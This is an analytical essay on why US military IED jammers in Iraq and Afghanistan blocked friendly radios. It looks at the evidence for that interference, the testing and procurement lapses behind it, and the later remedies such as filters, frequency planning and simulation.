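A jammer that blocks friendly radios can lose much of its benefit because crews switch it off. The share of radio-controlled bombs that a jammer stops is roughly its success rate while it is on, multiplied by the share of attacks during which it is on. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model stops 90 percent of these bombs while on but blocks the radio, so crews have it on for only half of the attacks. It stops 45 percent overall. A weaker model that stops 70 percent but leaves the radio usable, and is on for 90 percent of attacks, stops 63 percent. Range tests that measured only the success rate would wrongly rank the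 first model higher.

Switching off a jammer to use the radio may have reduced protection more than the time switched off suggests. Crews most needed to talk when they were in trouble, such as after a bomb had gone off, when there might be another close by. A jammer also protected other vehicles in the convoy. Early on, a convoy of four Humvees might have only two jammers, and nobody had worked out which vehicles should carry them. If one of those two crews switched off its jammer to make a call, the convoy lost half its jamming.

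Interference was one reason that jammers went unused, and lack of training was another. A former Marine commander recalled that when the jammers arrived, all his regiment knew was that "a box would show up that made the vehicles hotter." According to Microwave Journal, soldiers given unfamiliar equipment and almost no training often didn't believe that it worked. One unit parked two vehicles side by side and used the jammers' antenna masts as football goalposts. Jim Periard of Syracuse Research Corporation, the maker of Duke, remembered a period when soldiers "didn't want to use any system."

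Troops also kept leaving jammers off after the official assurances about interference. Kyle (2009), in *JED reminds Marines to jam IEDs*, described a roadside device at the Marines' training centre at Twentynine Palms, California, that set off a mock bomb if it detected no jammer running in a passing vehicle. The instructors wanted Marines to get used to switching their jammers on before they deployed, and Kyle doesn't mention interference as a reason Marines left them off. Fixing the radios would probably have led some crews, but not all, to use their jammers again.

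### How strong the evidence is

Nearly all of this evidence is testimony from officials, officers and contractors, much of it anonymous. It is enough to establish that the interference was real and widespread, but it provides very little information about how often any particular system failed, for how long, or on what share of patrols. Macy's phrase "more than acceptable" is about the closest thing to a rate in the public record.

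The published accounts are also less independent than they look, because Miles, Government Executive and Route Fifty all drew on speeches at the same Pentagon spectrum conference in December 2006. Several speakers had something to gain. Atkins ran a new office set up to reduce interference, and Macy belonged to the service that was sending specialists to help the Army with its jammers.

But people with the opposite interest gave the same account. Wallace and Buckhout both wanted to show that the Army had the problem under control, yet Wallace conceded that soldiers had been switching jammers off. The Navy's request is even stronger evidence, because the command that managed the jammers was describing a fault in its own equipment. But the command wrote only that jammers *can* cause a total loss of communications, so the request doesn't show how often they did.

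The military evidently had more detailed records. The U.S. Army's *The United States Army Concept Capability Plan for Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (December 2007) cites "many after action reports" describing spectrum managers who couldn't prevent "potentially life threatening frequency fratricide incidents", even with their planning software. It lists portable jammers among the transmitters that troops were using, but doesn't state how many incidents there were, how many involved jammers or whether anyone had died.

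There appears to be no public count of casualties caused by the interference. Government Executive stated that casualties had resulted, but gave no number, date or example. A reliable count would be difficult even with the classified files. If a jammer blocks a call for help, the people who should have heard it may have no record that anyone called. Investigators would also have to judge whether a wounded soldier would have lived if the helicopter had come sooner, and weigh any such deaths against the lives the jammers saved, which nobody could observe directly either.

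A senior officer in Baghdad told Atkinson that investigations of some fatal attacks had found a bomb triggered on a frequency that "could have been stopped by proper jamming." A suitable jammer, properly used, would therefore have protected the people who died, but the officer didn't explain why they lacked that protection. Electronic fratricide contributed to the deaths if the crew had switched the jammer off to use the radio, or if another jammer had interfered with it. But the jammer could equally have had an outdated loadset, been badly installed or still been in its container, and some of the vehicles may not have had one. The officer didn't say how many attacks fell into each group, or how many there were altogether.

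## In what sense the interference went unexamined

Saying that the interference went unexamined could mean that nobody could have foreseen it, that experts could have foreseen it but the people buying jammers didn't ask them, that the Army tested for it too late, or that officials knew about it and sent the jammers anyway. Each possibility would call for a different remedy. For example, more research might reveal a danger that nobody can yet foresee, but it wouldn't address one that officials have already accepted.

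Specialists foresaw this kind of interference, so ignorance of the physics wasn't the problem. The other three explanations each fit part of what happened. In 2003 the buyers apparently didn't ask anyone who could tell them whether the jammers would interfere with friendly radios. In 2004 the Army tested jammers that it had already sent to Iraq. From early 2005 the military kept ordering jammers, although the Army had found that some blocked its radios.

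### Warnings before 2003

*Spectrum Management and Electromagnetic Compatibility Issues in the Department of Defense* (Parnell, Crain and Hiebert, 1991), a survey for the Pentagon by the research organisation RAND, warned that friendly electronic warfare systems could cause unintended interference just as an enemy's could. It said that testing such equipment by itself was inadequate, because every device has to work among transmitters that are hard to predict, many of them on its own side. The survey addressed a broad audience and assumed little or no technical knowledge, so officials who weren't engineers could follow the warning.

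Two incidents had already drawn attention to the problem. Some people blamed incompatible electronics for the loss of HMS Sheffield, a British destroyer, in the 1982 Falklands War, although the RAND researchers described this as anecdotal. Concerns about interference during the 1986 American air raid on Libya helped prompt the House Armed Services Committee to hold an inquiry in 1989 into how the armed forces prevented interference between their systems. The Pentagon also set up a three-year test force to study interference in operations involving more than one service. Duncan Hunter was chairing the House Armed Services Committee when he fought to keep the Warlock line open in 2004.

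Troops later complained about jammers blocking radios in the same Humvee. This was interference within a single platform, the kind the military had the most experience with. According to Parnell and colleagues, engineers had traditionally worried about systems installed on one platform, such as an aircraft, and had paid much less attention to interference between platforms or between services.

Nobody could have predicted the full mixture of signals in Baghdad, though. *Electronic Weapons* (2006), a commentary on the military news site StrategyPage, argued that experts had long warned of such interference, but that new equipment could transmit in too many combinations for anyone to know the overall effect. That is believable, since there were at least 231 pairs of devices to check. But that difficulty doesn't excuse missing the simplest case, one jammer beside one standard Army radio, which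 engineers could have worked out on paper or tested in a car park.

### What the rules required

American rules also required someone to check for interference. The Pentagon started its first radio compatibility programme in 1960 and formalised it in a directive in 1967. The Department of Defense's *Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC) Guide for Platforms, Systems and Equipment* (1981), a handbook for managers, explained how to build compatibility into equipment at every stage from concept to deployment. The version of the directive in force when the first jammers went overseas dated from August 1990.

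Another directive, the Department of Defense's *Electronic Warfare (EW) and Command and Control Warfare (C2W) Countermeasures* (1992), dealt specifically with electronic warfare equipment. It required officials to evaluate the potential for mutual interference between American and allied systems before production. It also made an under secretary responsible for approving "quick reaction capability programs", so the department knew that the services would sometimes buy in a hurry, but it didn't exempt those programs from the rule on interference.

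A new transmitter also needed permission to use the spectrum. As Parnell and colleagues described the procedure, the equipment's sponsor first applied for an allocation, a band in which it could operate. Other military users, regional commanders and host nations commented, and ECAC, the Pentagon's compatibility centre, assessed the likely interference. Officials then certified that the equipment kept to the terms of its allocation and assigned it frequencies for particular times and places. According to GAO's *Spectrum Management in Defense Acquisitions* (2003), Pentagon policy required certification before anyone signed a contract for full-scale development, production or procurement.

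All this could take a long time. The RAND researchers cited a military data link whose developers first asked for an allocation in 1976. Because it would share a band with aircraft navigation systems, they had to run many tests and analyses to show that the two could coexist. Acorn, by contrast, reached Bagram 45 days after the first request, so its sponsors almost certainly hadn't completed the normal procedure.

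The Pentagon released few details about Warlock, according to Nextgov's *Insurgents years ago obtained U.S. systems used to stop IEDs* (2010). No public document shows whether anyone applied for certification for the jammers, obtained a waiver or ignored the requirement. An old approval for Shortstop wouldn't have been enough, because the engineers who turned it into Warlock Green changed its chips and antenna. Either nobody carried out the evaluation the 1992 directive required, or the people who did it missed or disregarded the effect on ordinary Army radios.

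Skipping these steps was common even in peacetime. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's spectrum procedures between April 2002 and March 2003, before the jammers were an issue, and found that weapons programmes had often failed to get information about spectrum early or act on it. Most looked for it only at later stages, when they might already have made the main design decisions, and some fielded equipment before obtaining certification. Some programme managers didn't know about the requirement, the guidance was out of date, and nobody enforced the rule effectively. Two years earlier, GAO's *DOD Spectrum Management* had judged the Pentagon's revised procedures for preventing interference too new to evaluate.

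The Pentagon agreed with the 2003 findings but maintained that a missing certificate shouldn't stop a programme from moving to its next stage. GAO replied that managers were unlikely to change without stronger enforcement, because they had to pass each stage to get their next round of funding. It addressed its report to four members of Congress, including Hunter.

### The Army's 2004 test

In 2004 the Army tested whether its jammers and radios could work together, and found that some of the jammers prevented usable communications. The public knows of this result through press accounts of a leaked report, apparently from May of that year. The result is the decisive evidence on what the Army knew, because it shows that people inside the Army had looked for the interference and found it.

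By then more than 500 mobile jammers had reached Iraq, so the test came too late for the crews already using them. But those 500 were only about 2 percent of the more than 30,000 that would be there by 2007, and nearly all the others arrived after the finding. The conclusion would be the same for any test date before January 2005, when the Army ordered another 1,440 Warlocks.

Between the test and that order, the Pentagon reissued its compatibility rules as *DoD Electromagnetic Environmental Effects (E3) Program* (2004), dated September 8. The rules called for "built-in design compatibility" in preference to "after-the-fact remedial measures", and required programmes to identify and assess interference problems before production. The military instead bought the jammers first and looked for remedies afterwards.

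It is harder to establish whether officials accepted the interference than whether the Army had found it. The people who signed the orders may not have seen the test report, and no public account names anyone who read it. The best-documented argument about buying jammers took place in December 2004, over replacing Warlock with Duke. Atkinson quoted Joseph Votel, who ran the counter-IED task force, and Robert Simmons, the staff director of Hunter's committee, but the quotations don't mention radios.

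That winter, troops in Iraq were complaining that their jammers blocked radio calls, so ignorance is a less plausible excuse for later decisions. The Army still went ahead with its order for more than 8,000 jammers in March 2005, and the Marines expanded their Chameleon order in early 2006 after encouraging tests at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and elsewhere. Atkinson did not report whether those tests included friendly radios.

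"Known and accepted" fairly describes these later orders if accepting the interference means carrying on despite it. There is no public evidence that any official weighed the radio calls troops would lose against the bombs the jammers would stop and decided the loss was worth it. Such a comparison might well have favoured the jammers, but commanders would also have known what they were giving up, and crews could have learned of the problem before a patrol rather than during one.

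### Why nobody caught it sooner

One cause was that the Army had lost most of its expertise in electronic warfare. After the Cold War it kept some skills, such as eavesdropping on enemy signals, but let much of the rest lapse. Rear Admiral Arch Macy told Atkinson that this had been fine for conditions in 1990 and even 2002, until the enemy "changed the rules of the game". An Army scientist said that by early 2005 the service "didn't have the competency" to deal with the electromagnetic spectrum.

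In *Electronic Warfare and Organizational Encopresis*, King (2019), an Army intelligence officer, blamed his own branch for this. It was responsible for electronic warfare from 1955 to 2005 but cared more about intercepting signals than jamming them. In the late 1980s the Army's main ground jammer was Trafficjam, which weighed more than 10,000 pounds. The Army withdrew it in the early 2000s. It planned for a newer system, Prophet, to jam as well as listen, but never added the jamming. After the 1991 Gulf War the Army relied largely on Air Force aircraft for jamming.

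King's monograph is one officer's argument, mainly about attacking an enemy's communications. Protecting friendly radios is a different skill, but an Army with more jamming specialists would have had more people who knew what a powerful transmitter does to a nearby receiver.

Other parts of the military did have such people. The Navy had long experience of electronic combat, and ECAC had been analysing interference between systems since 1961. Parnell and colleagues had complained that specialists in compatibility and specialists in electronic warfare were "unnecessarily segregated", although they worked on the same problem from two sides. Votel's task force was poorly placed to bring these specialists together, because Votel called himself "a C student" on the subject and most of his staff were contractors or officers on loan for a few months.

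The buyers did consult experts. The Navy specialists at Indian Head and the Army engineers at Fort Monmouth, who adapted the first jammers, understood radio. Commanders had asked them for a device that would stop bombs, and they delivered one, but nobody seems to have been responsible for asking what other signals it would block.

The services made that worse by buying jammers separately. In its 2009 review, GAO described coordination among the Pentagon's early counter-IED efforts as informal and ad hoc, and noted that the Army's original task force had neither the money nor the authority for a department-wide effort. A service could test the jammer it was buying without having to test it beside one bought by another service. "There was no coordination," Macy told Atkinson, explaining why jammers interfered with each other and with radios.

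The same task force made a similar mistake that had nothing to do with radio. It spent $9.4 million on 728 armoured suits for the gunners who stood in Humvee turrets. The suits were too hot, so engineers added cooling units from helicopters and plugged them into the vehicles, which "fried the vehicle alternators", according to an Army colonel. "We hadn't thought this through," the colonel added. Anyone who knew how much current a Humvee could supply might have predicted this, so a shortage of electronic warfare experts can't be the whole explanation for the jammers. The task force also tended to judge a device by how it helped the soldier, without checking its effect on the vehicle.

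Secrecy probably made checking harder, too, because people who design and manage radios can't warn of trouble from a transmitter they don't know about. Shachtman wrote that soldiers refused to acknowledge that the jammers existed, and that the military promptly escorted reporters out of the country for mentioning them. Classification rules kept even close allies from seeing secret material. Atkinson reported that this made it "annoyingly difficult" to use what the British had learned from decades of bombs in Northern Ireland.

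There were good reasons for the secrecy. According to Nextgov, Army counterintelligence reported in 2008 that insurgents in Afghanistan had recovered several Warlocks, and that these might have gone to Iran for study. Secrecy was an obstacle to testing, but the Army managed to run its 2004 test under the same rules, and no one has published a case in which classification stopped a particular compatibility test.

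Finally, managing the spectrum in Iraq was very difficult even for people who understood it. American troops were trying to keep track of 82,000 frequencies and more than 300 databases, many of which couldn't exchange information. About 150,000 coalition troops were transmitting, and the pattern of transmissions changed whenever a new contingent arrived, sometimes with old Warsaw Pact equipment. Urgent Communications quoted Dakota Wood, a defence analyst in Washington, contrasting this with the Cold War, when spectrum managers mostly planned for their own force and had a good idea of what equipment the enemy used.

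### Whether urgency caused the omission

Stu Timerman, the Army's spectrum director, defended the early jammers by citing urgency. Urgency explains why the Army wanted jammers quickly. It explains the failure to check them against radios only if there was no time for a check, officials would have made one if they had had time, and the check would have exposed the problem.

There was certainly no time in 2003 for the full approval procedure, which could take years. A rough check is much quicker. It needs a vehicle, a jammer, the radio the troops already use, and someone to drive off with a second radio and call in. Such a check would not measure the interference precisely or cover every loadset, but a radio that went dead would be hard to miss. Nothing in the public record suggests that the Army couldn't have spared a day for this during the 45 days it took to deliver Acorn or the months it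 took to prepare Warlock Green. The 2004 test also shows that the Army could examine compatibility during the war.

Officials probably would not have checked for interference even with more time. The best evidence is GAO's 2003 finding that many ordinary programmes, with years to spare, still left spectrum questions until late. Abizaid's "51 percent" standard also gave the task force no reason to look at radios, however long it had.

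The military bought the CVRJ, its next-generation vehicle jammer, in 2007, four years into the war, yet the design still needed at least 20 proposed corrections after the contract award. GAO did not link any of them to blocked radios, so they are evidence of late testing in general. They do show that the military was still finding faults after purchase well beyond the rushed first year of the war.

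A check would have exposed some problems but might have missed others. Duke is the main example of a jammer that still struggled after the Pentagon held it back for further tests. A few months after it deployed, "it was looking like a turkey", a senior Pentagon official told Atkinson.

Testing on ranges had not prepared Duke for Baghdad's radio environment, which seemed to vary by neighbourhood, season and time of day. An Army logistician admitted that nobody had mapped the normal background of taxi radios, doorbells, garage door openers and satellite links before the jammers arrived. Duke was a reactive jammer, so it had to pick out suspect signals from this background. The Pentagon later spent millions of dollars trying to reproduce Baghdad's airwaves in laboratories and at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

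The Army could have found the radio interference by testing in New Jersey, even though it could not have found Duke's problem there. Duke reportedly had trouble coping with thousands of unfamiliar signals, which a desert range couldn't supply. But a jammer that drowns out the radio on its own vehicle does so almost anywhere, whatever the background noise, so Duke's case doesn't show that testing for interference would have made little difference.

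So urgency explains only part of the omission. It accounts for skipping the formal procedure in 2002 and 2003, but not for skipping a rough check. After May 2004 the Army had the test result, so urgency can't explain a lack of knowledge. From then on, it could only be a reason for tolerating the interference, and whether it was a sufficient reason depends on how much good the jammers did.

### Whether the jammers could wait

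The best defence of the buyers is that the jammers saved lives and that any delay would have led to more deaths. The early models had an effect. One class of radio trigger accounted for a substantial majority of radio-controlled bombs in June 2004 but only about 6 percent by the summer of 2005, when the Pentagon reported 4,200 portable jammers in Iraq. Atkinson credited jammers designed for that class. The bombmakers soon switched to other triggers.

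The larger decline came later, when the share of IEDs in Iraq that used radio fell from less than half in the summer of 2006 to about 10 percent by the autumn of 2007. In early 2006 the share was 70 percent in the worst areas, so measuring the national decline from that figure would overstate it.

The number of radio-controlled bombs almost certainly fell a great deal, so growth in other kinds of bomb can't fully explain their falling share. GAO counted somewhat more than 2,000 IED incidents in June 2006, of which perhaps 1,000, at most, involved radio. There were 20,781 attacks in the first seven months of 2007, or almost 3,000 a month. If the number of radio-controlled bombs had stayed at 1,000 a month, their share would have fallen only to about a third. A share of 10 percent means roughly 300 a month. These are rough estimates, because the percentages are approximate and the two totals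 come from different sources.

We can't tell from these figures how many lives the jammers saved. The Pentagon wanted to force bombmakers to use cruder triggers, and it succeeded, but IEDs of all kinds still killed 440 American troops between January and early October 2007. Someone a jammer saved from a radio-controlled bomb might have been killed by another kind a month later. Armour, training, the hunt for bombmakers and the jammers themselves were also changing over the same period. No one has published a comparison of similar units with and without jammers.

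The figures also show only that having jammers was better than having none, which hardly anyone disputes. The main question is whether the military had to choose between sending jammers and testing them beside radios, and the figures don't show that it did. The military could have sent the jammers immediately and tested them at the same time.

Test ranges and specialists were scarce, which is the obvious objection to testing jammers both against bombs and for compatibility with radios. In 2006 a staff member told Hunter that a new backpack jammer still had 163 rounds of tests to go at Yuma. Hunter angrily accused Montgomery Meigs, the head of JIEDDO, of having "the slows". Meigs answered that the jammer wasn't ready and that Duke's problems had disrupted the schedule. More compatibility tests would have lengthened that queue, and each one might have delayed a test of whether a jammer stopped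 bombs. The shortage was a serious obstacle to a full programme covering hundreds of combinations, but much less of an obstacle to a rough check of the most common jammers beside the most common radios, which didn't require Yuma. The Pentagon also had money for such checks, since it spent more than $1 billion on jammers in 2006 alone.

Testing the jammers with friendly radios while fielding them would have helped even before anyone had a technical fix. If the Army had told patrol leaders which jammers blocked which radios, they could have agreed on hand signals or decided in advance who would switch off and when. The Army could also have required compatibility in the next contract.

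The defence is therefore strong for the first hundred or so Warlocks in the summer of 2003, because the troops had almost nothing else and a crew could always turn the jammer off. It is much weaker for the thousands that the military ordered from January 2005 onwards. By then the Army had its own test result and a winter of complaints, and it could have started work on a remedy without holding back any jammers. Some of that work may have gone on in secret. In January 2007, about 32 months after the Army's test, the Navy publicly requested equipment to let jammers and radios operate together.

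## How jammers and radios were made to work together

A jammer blocks a radio most easily when both use the same frequency in the same place at the same time. Coordination keeps them on different frequencies through shared plans, suitable loadsets and trained staff. When they take turns, one device stops transmitting, sometimes for only milliseconds, while the other transmits. Separation and filtering weaken the jammer's signal before it reaches the radio's circuits. Simulation can predict which combinations of devices need one of these remedies.

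### Frequency plans and trained staff

To coordinate jammers and radios, somebody has to know which channels the troops need and which frequencies the local bombmakers use, then choose a loadset that jams the bombmakers' frequencies but not the troops' channels. Where the two overlap, the unit has to move its radios to other channels or accept losing some calls or some protection. The plan works only if every unit within range follows it.

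The weeks-long loadset cycle made this harder. The National Security Agency and specialists from the Navy and Army all analysed the list of trigger frequencies, while hundreds of new jammers arrived each month. A senior defense official described the situation to Atkinson as "a mess."

The Army had hardly anyone who could do this work. An official quoted in Route Fifty's *Army shores up EM spectrum skills* (2007) said that at the start of the two wars the Army's electronic warfare capability "rested on the shoulders of one contractor". Captain David Harrison, a naval officer who spent the winter of 2005–06 in Baghdad trying to fix the jammers, reported that the troops badly needed people who understood electronic warfare. Montgomery Meigs, the head of JIEDDO, came back from Baghdad in February with much the same view. Harrison and Colonel Kevin Lutz, who commanded the counter-IED brigade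 in Iraq, calculated that they needed nearly 300 electronic warfare officers, and the Navy agreed to send them.

The first 33 Navy specialists reached Baghdad on April 15, 2006, after brief training in Washington state. They came from submarines, surface ships and aviation, and most had presumably never worked with a Humvee. By November there were 295 Navy and 26 Air Force specialists in Iraq, according to StrategyPage (2006).

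Fox News' *Navy Specialists at Front of IED Fight* describes what some of the Navy specialists found. Lieutenant Mark Dye went to a base in northern Iraq where roadside bombs had killed 22 soldiers in seven months. The soldiers had jammers, but nobody had taught them to use them properly or made sure that patrols took them along. At another base, Senior Chief Terry Thomas found several jammers sitting unused. Others had stopped working because nobody had maintained them, and troops had taken them on patrol without realising this.

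So the specialists both got idle and broken jammers running and taught soldiers how to keep jammers and radios from conflicting. Reports of their success rarely distinguish between the two. When the military gave Dye and others Bronze Stars, it credited them with helping to reduce monthly American deaths from IEDs from 90 to 17. Those figures include deaths from every kind of IED, even those that no jammer could stop, so they are weak evidence of the specialists' own effect and don't measure whether radios worked better.

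The Army meanwhile tried to build its own electronic warfare staff. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who commanded the multinational corps in Iraq, asked in 2006 for a new job category in the field, according to AFCEA. The U.S. Army's *Army initiates electronic warfare capability* dates the response from Army headquarters to that April, when the Navy's help had already proved useful. By November the Army was planning to train or transfer nearly 3,000 officers and sergeants within 18 months, and it later set March 2008 as the date for replacing the Navy's specialists in Iraq.

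It missed that date by a wide margin. *Electronic Warfare Officers Keep Soldiers Safe* (Loyd, 2008) reported that in November 2008 the electronic warfare officers of one Army brigade in Iraq were a Navy commander whose field was nuclear engineering and an Air Force lieutenant who normally managed air battles and had studied electronic warfare for a month. The Army's first eight warrant officers in the new specialty graduated from a 16-week course in July 2009 (Young, 2009, *First electronic warfare warrant officers graduate*). In January 2010 the joint squadron that the Navy had formed in Baghdad in May 2006 was still responsible for fielding and maintaining the jammers in Iraq and training troops to use them. Its officers rode along on convoys to check how Marines used the equipment (II Marine Expeditionary Force, 2010, *Service members bring electronic warfare to the ground in Iraq*).

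Coordination also depends on continued training. Contractors had run a jammer course at Camp Buehring in Kuwait since 2010, but it lapsed for ten months during the COVID-19 pandemic, and soldiers went into Iraq and Syria without proper training. Sweeney (2021), in *Updated electronic warfare course resumes at Camp Buehring*, recounts how two National Guard warrant officers discovered the gap after they arrived and offered to teach the class themselves. Their first course had three graduates.

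### Taking turns

Crews who switched off their jammers to talk were already taking turns, and so were the bomb squads who stopped work while Compass Call was flying. Those gaps could last minutes or hours, but an automatic system can shorten them to milliseconds and repeat them many times a second. The jammer pauses, the radio sends a short burst of stored speech, and the jammer resumes. The receiving radio joins the bursts so the listener hears continuous speech. The gaps must be too short for a triggerman to use.

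An ordinary FM radio can't work this way because it transmits continuously while the operator is speaking. A digital radio can, but it loses range. If the jammer is silent for a tenth of the time, the radio has to send its data ten times as fast to keep up. At the same power, each bit then carries a tenth of the energy, a loss of 10 dB. By the plane-earth formula, a radio that could reach 10 kilometres would reach about 5.6.

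All the jammers within range also have to stop transmitting at the same time, because one that is out of step will fill the gap with noise, so they need accurate clocks. Two clocks that drift apart by one part in a million will disagree by 3.6 milliseconds after an hour, which is enough to ruin a schedule built on gaps of a few milliseconds. Many devices correct their clocks by GPS, but a jammer may block GPS signals too.

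A more selective method leaves the jammer running and opens one channel at a time. Many military radios hop between frequencies in a secret order, and a jammer that knows the order can avoid each channel just as the radio moves to it. This gives up very little protection, since one radio channel was a four-thousandth of the 100 megahertz that the jammer covered in the invented example. However, the jammer still transmits on the neighbouring channels, so it can overload the radio's amplifier. It also has to store or receive the secret order, which is a serious risk because insurgents sometimes recovered jammers.

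A shared schedule could also prevent the "deadly embrace" between two reactive jammers, because if both stop to listen at the same moment, neither detects the other. The schedule would require a common timing standard across jammer models that different firms had built for different services, many of them in secret.

### Separation and filters

The simplest remedy was to put the jammer and the radio in different vehicles. The leaked report on the Army's 2004 test recommended this after finding that Warlock Red blocked communication on three of the Army's most common radio systems. But Shachtman pointed out that this left a soldier with a jammer in his Humvee cut off from the rest of his convoy (quoted on the blog Bayou Renaissance Man, 2011).

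Moving the jammer to the next vehicle may not even be enough for the radio to receive the distant call. Suppose the two antennas in the invented example were 2 metres apart, and the jammer moves to a vehicle 50 metres away. In free space, the extra distance weakens its signal by about 28 dB (20 log₁₀ 25). The jammer's signal was 95 dB stronger than the distant call, so it would still be 67 dB stronger, or about five million times as strong.

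Engineers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division in Virginia confirmed in the division's *Electromagnetic Environmental Effects* that separation had not worked on ground vehicles. They thought of such a vehicle as "a ship on wheels" because it carried many transmitters in very little space, a problem the Navy had dealt with since it first put radios on ships.

Filters were a better solution, as the repair of Blue Force Tracking shows. Dahlgren's engineers tried several prototype filters with some success. The work sped up when the Army office that ran the tracking system joined in and had the manufacturer build a new version of the tracker with a built-in filter. An Army laboratory provided test facilities and experienced staff, and the services fielded the result within months. The tracker was relatively easy to fix because one manufacturer could change the design. A filter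 also works best when the wanted signal stays in a known band, as a satellite link normally does.

Cancellation can, in principle, separate the radio's signal from the jammer's even when the jammer has to cover the radio's own channel, which a filter can't do. As in noise-cancelling headphones, the radio subtracts a copy of the unwanted signal, which it gets from the jammer by cable, from whatever the antenna picks up. *TrellisWare JADIC*, a product description from the seller AT Communication, presents one such system as a way to use radios beside the CVRJ. Weakening the jammer by 60 dB requires a copy that matches the original's amplitude to within one part in a thousand, and the 101 dB needed to restore the full 10 kilometres in the invented example would require about one part in 110,000. The radio would also still pick up the jammer on the next vehicle, because the cable carries only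 the signal from its own vehicle's jammer.

### The Cosite trial in Afghanistan

The best public account of filters on voice radios comes from a trial at Bagram. Central Command had filed an urgent operational need for equipment that would let troops jam and talk at the same time. Boland's *Breakthrough Continues Comms When Jamming IEDs* reports that Army engineers responded with the Cosite Mitigation System. The system puts hardware on both the jammer and the radio, which makes sense because a filter on only one of them can't prevent both receiver overload and stray jammer energy in the radio's channel.

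Six engineers travelled to Bagram and installed the system in armoured vehicles belonging to the Army's 86th Infantry Brigade Combat Team. Patrols could then reach their headquarters from up to 80 kilometres away with their jammers running. The soldiers liked the system and immediately asked for ten more, bringing the total to 22. The regional task force's communications officer recommended fitting it throughout Afghanistan.

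To reach 80 kilometres, the patrols must have had the help of high ground, a relay or a satellite. Because of the curve of the earth, two antennas 2 metres high have a direct line to each other only at distances of less than 12 kilometres. At 80 kilometres, one of them would have to be more than 300 metres up. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a filtered radio will reach 80 kilometres on flat land. Boland also gives no range for the same radios with the jammers off, which would have shown how much interference remained. But the troops' request for more is good evidence that the system made a noticeable difference.

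If a filter stops a jammer from transmitting in a band, the jammer no longer protects anyone from a bomb that uses that band. Engineers therefore have to know which friendly radios matter most before they design the filter, and fitting one is partly a decision about which risks the troops should accept.

### Predicting interference

CMAST, the Naval Research Laboratory's simulator, was a modified version of software the laboratory already used to model radios and radar. It follows a convoy along its route and calculates signal strengths at regular points, accounting for terrain, buildings, soil and weather. For a reactive jammer, it also calculates whether the triggerman's signal reaches the jammer strongly enough to activate it. It then uses a database of laboratory measurements showing what it took for each jammer to defeat each kind of trigger. The screen shows a circle around the vehicle,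 green where the jammer would defeat a bomb and red where it would not.

Sjoberg and colleagues reported a "good correlation" between the simulator's predictions and tests on an outdoor range. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they gave no figures and had set up the simulator with values from such tests. The tests also measured how well the jammers stopped bombs. The simulator could predict that accurately and still be wrong about a jammer's effect on a radio on the same roof, where small details of wiring and antenna position matter much more.

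Dahlgren's engineers added jammers to a second program, AESOP, which the Navy had developed for planning frequencies at sea. AESOP predicts interference between systems, including the extra signals that intermodulation creates, and shows on a map how well units will be able to communicate. Such a tool could warn a planner before a convoy left, but only about transmitters that someone had entered and whose data were still correct. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, AESOP's staff found that the official records for some Navy equipment were out of date.

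By about 2009 Navy engineers were also testing directly whether two types of jammer could suppress a bomb together without undermining each other, and whether jammers and other electronics could operate at the same time on one vehicle. The engineers sat on the boards that chose new jammers, where they explained these results. The findings influenced the specifications of the next generation, and the engineers reported that its first two versions were more compatible with other equipment. They also tested whether transmissions from the vehicles could set off nearby ordnance, and sent troops safe separation distances, which addressed one of the fears behind the old rumours.

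### Whether the problem was solved

In March 2007, General William Wallace credited the specialists the Navy had placed in every Army battalion that needed help. "For the present, it has certainly solved the problem", he said, according to Route Fifty. His one piece of evidence was that he had heard no complaints about jammers on a recent trip to the Middle East.

Wallace may well have been right that things had improved. A specialist who moves a battalion's radios away from the frequencies its jammers cover can reduce interference the same day. But soldiers don't necessarily tell a visiting four-star general about their radio problems, and good planning can't stop a jammer from leaking energy into channels it isn't supposed to cover. The command that managed the jammers evidently thought a technical fix was still needed, since it had asked industry for one only two months earlier. In 2008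 the Navy was still inviting small firms to research interference between jammers and radios.

The Cosite trial is the strongest evidence against Wallace's claim of success. Boland described the system as the first technology that let soldiers keep talking by radio while they jammed. *Army R&D, PEO partner to train deploying Soldiers on new technology* (Thompson, 2010) reports that the 86th brigade was still preparing for Afghanistan in February 2010, so the trial took place at least three years after Wallace declared success. Boland was probably wrong to call the system the first, because the filter for Blue Force Tracking came earlier, though that system sends data rather than speech. The urgent request matters more than Boland's claim, because Central Command would hardly have asked for such equipment if its troops could already jam and talk at the same time.

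Wallace was talking about Iraq, and the trial was in Afghanistan, where the troops had newer vehicles and different terrain. Both statements could therefore be true if specialists had made the interference tolerable in one place and it remained, or came back, in another. A 2009 complaint that 200 systems at Bagram could not communicate with one another is consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence because mismatched software or data formats can also prevent systems from communicating.

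Dahlgren's engineers were nearly as confident as Wallace. They wrote that their work let jammers and other systems transmit at the same time and had "no doubt" saved lives. Yet in the same issue Virginia Hudson, who headed their department, complained that the Navy sometimes didn't consult her specialists until after it had designed and installed a system. "Solved for the present" fairly describes what the military had achieved by then, but each new radio, vehicle or loadset could bring the interference back. There were also only 22 Cosite systems, compared with the tens of thousands of jammers that the Pentagon had bought.

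### Crowded airwaves in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's planning and testing still lagged well after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had wound down. The Defense Science Board's *21st Century Military Operations in a Complex Electromagnetic Environment* (2015), a study by the Pentagon's outside advisers on technology, found that the best arrangement on the battlefield was a fixed plan drawn up in advance. It also found that the department had no simulations more complicated than one system against another, a serious gap when a single convoy can include several jammers and a dozen radios. The board wanted the armed forces to manage the spectrum together so that their signals wouldn't block each other.

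Since 2018, Pentagon rules have required weapons programmes to protect radios and radars from deliberate jamming and accidental interference. Three years later, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Pushes Testing For Electronic Warfare Vulnerabilities* quoted David Tremper, the Pentagon's director for electronic warfare, as saying that this protection was "still in its infancy". His office could offer programmes jamming equipment to test against, but had no authority to make them fix the problems they found. He said programmes cut such protection first when money was short. GAO had described a similar lack of enforcement in 2003.

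American test ranges still can't reproduce a crowded radio environment. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a fiscal year 2024 report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), said that no American range had enough transmitters, or enough kinds of them, to imitate a capable enemy's jammers with a realistic density of signals. The office was mainly concerned with enemy jamming, but it also called for tests to include neutral transmissions, such as commercial ones. Duke had lacked similar testing before it went to Baghdad. The ranges were also short of recording equipment, so when a system performed badly, testers often couldn't find out why.

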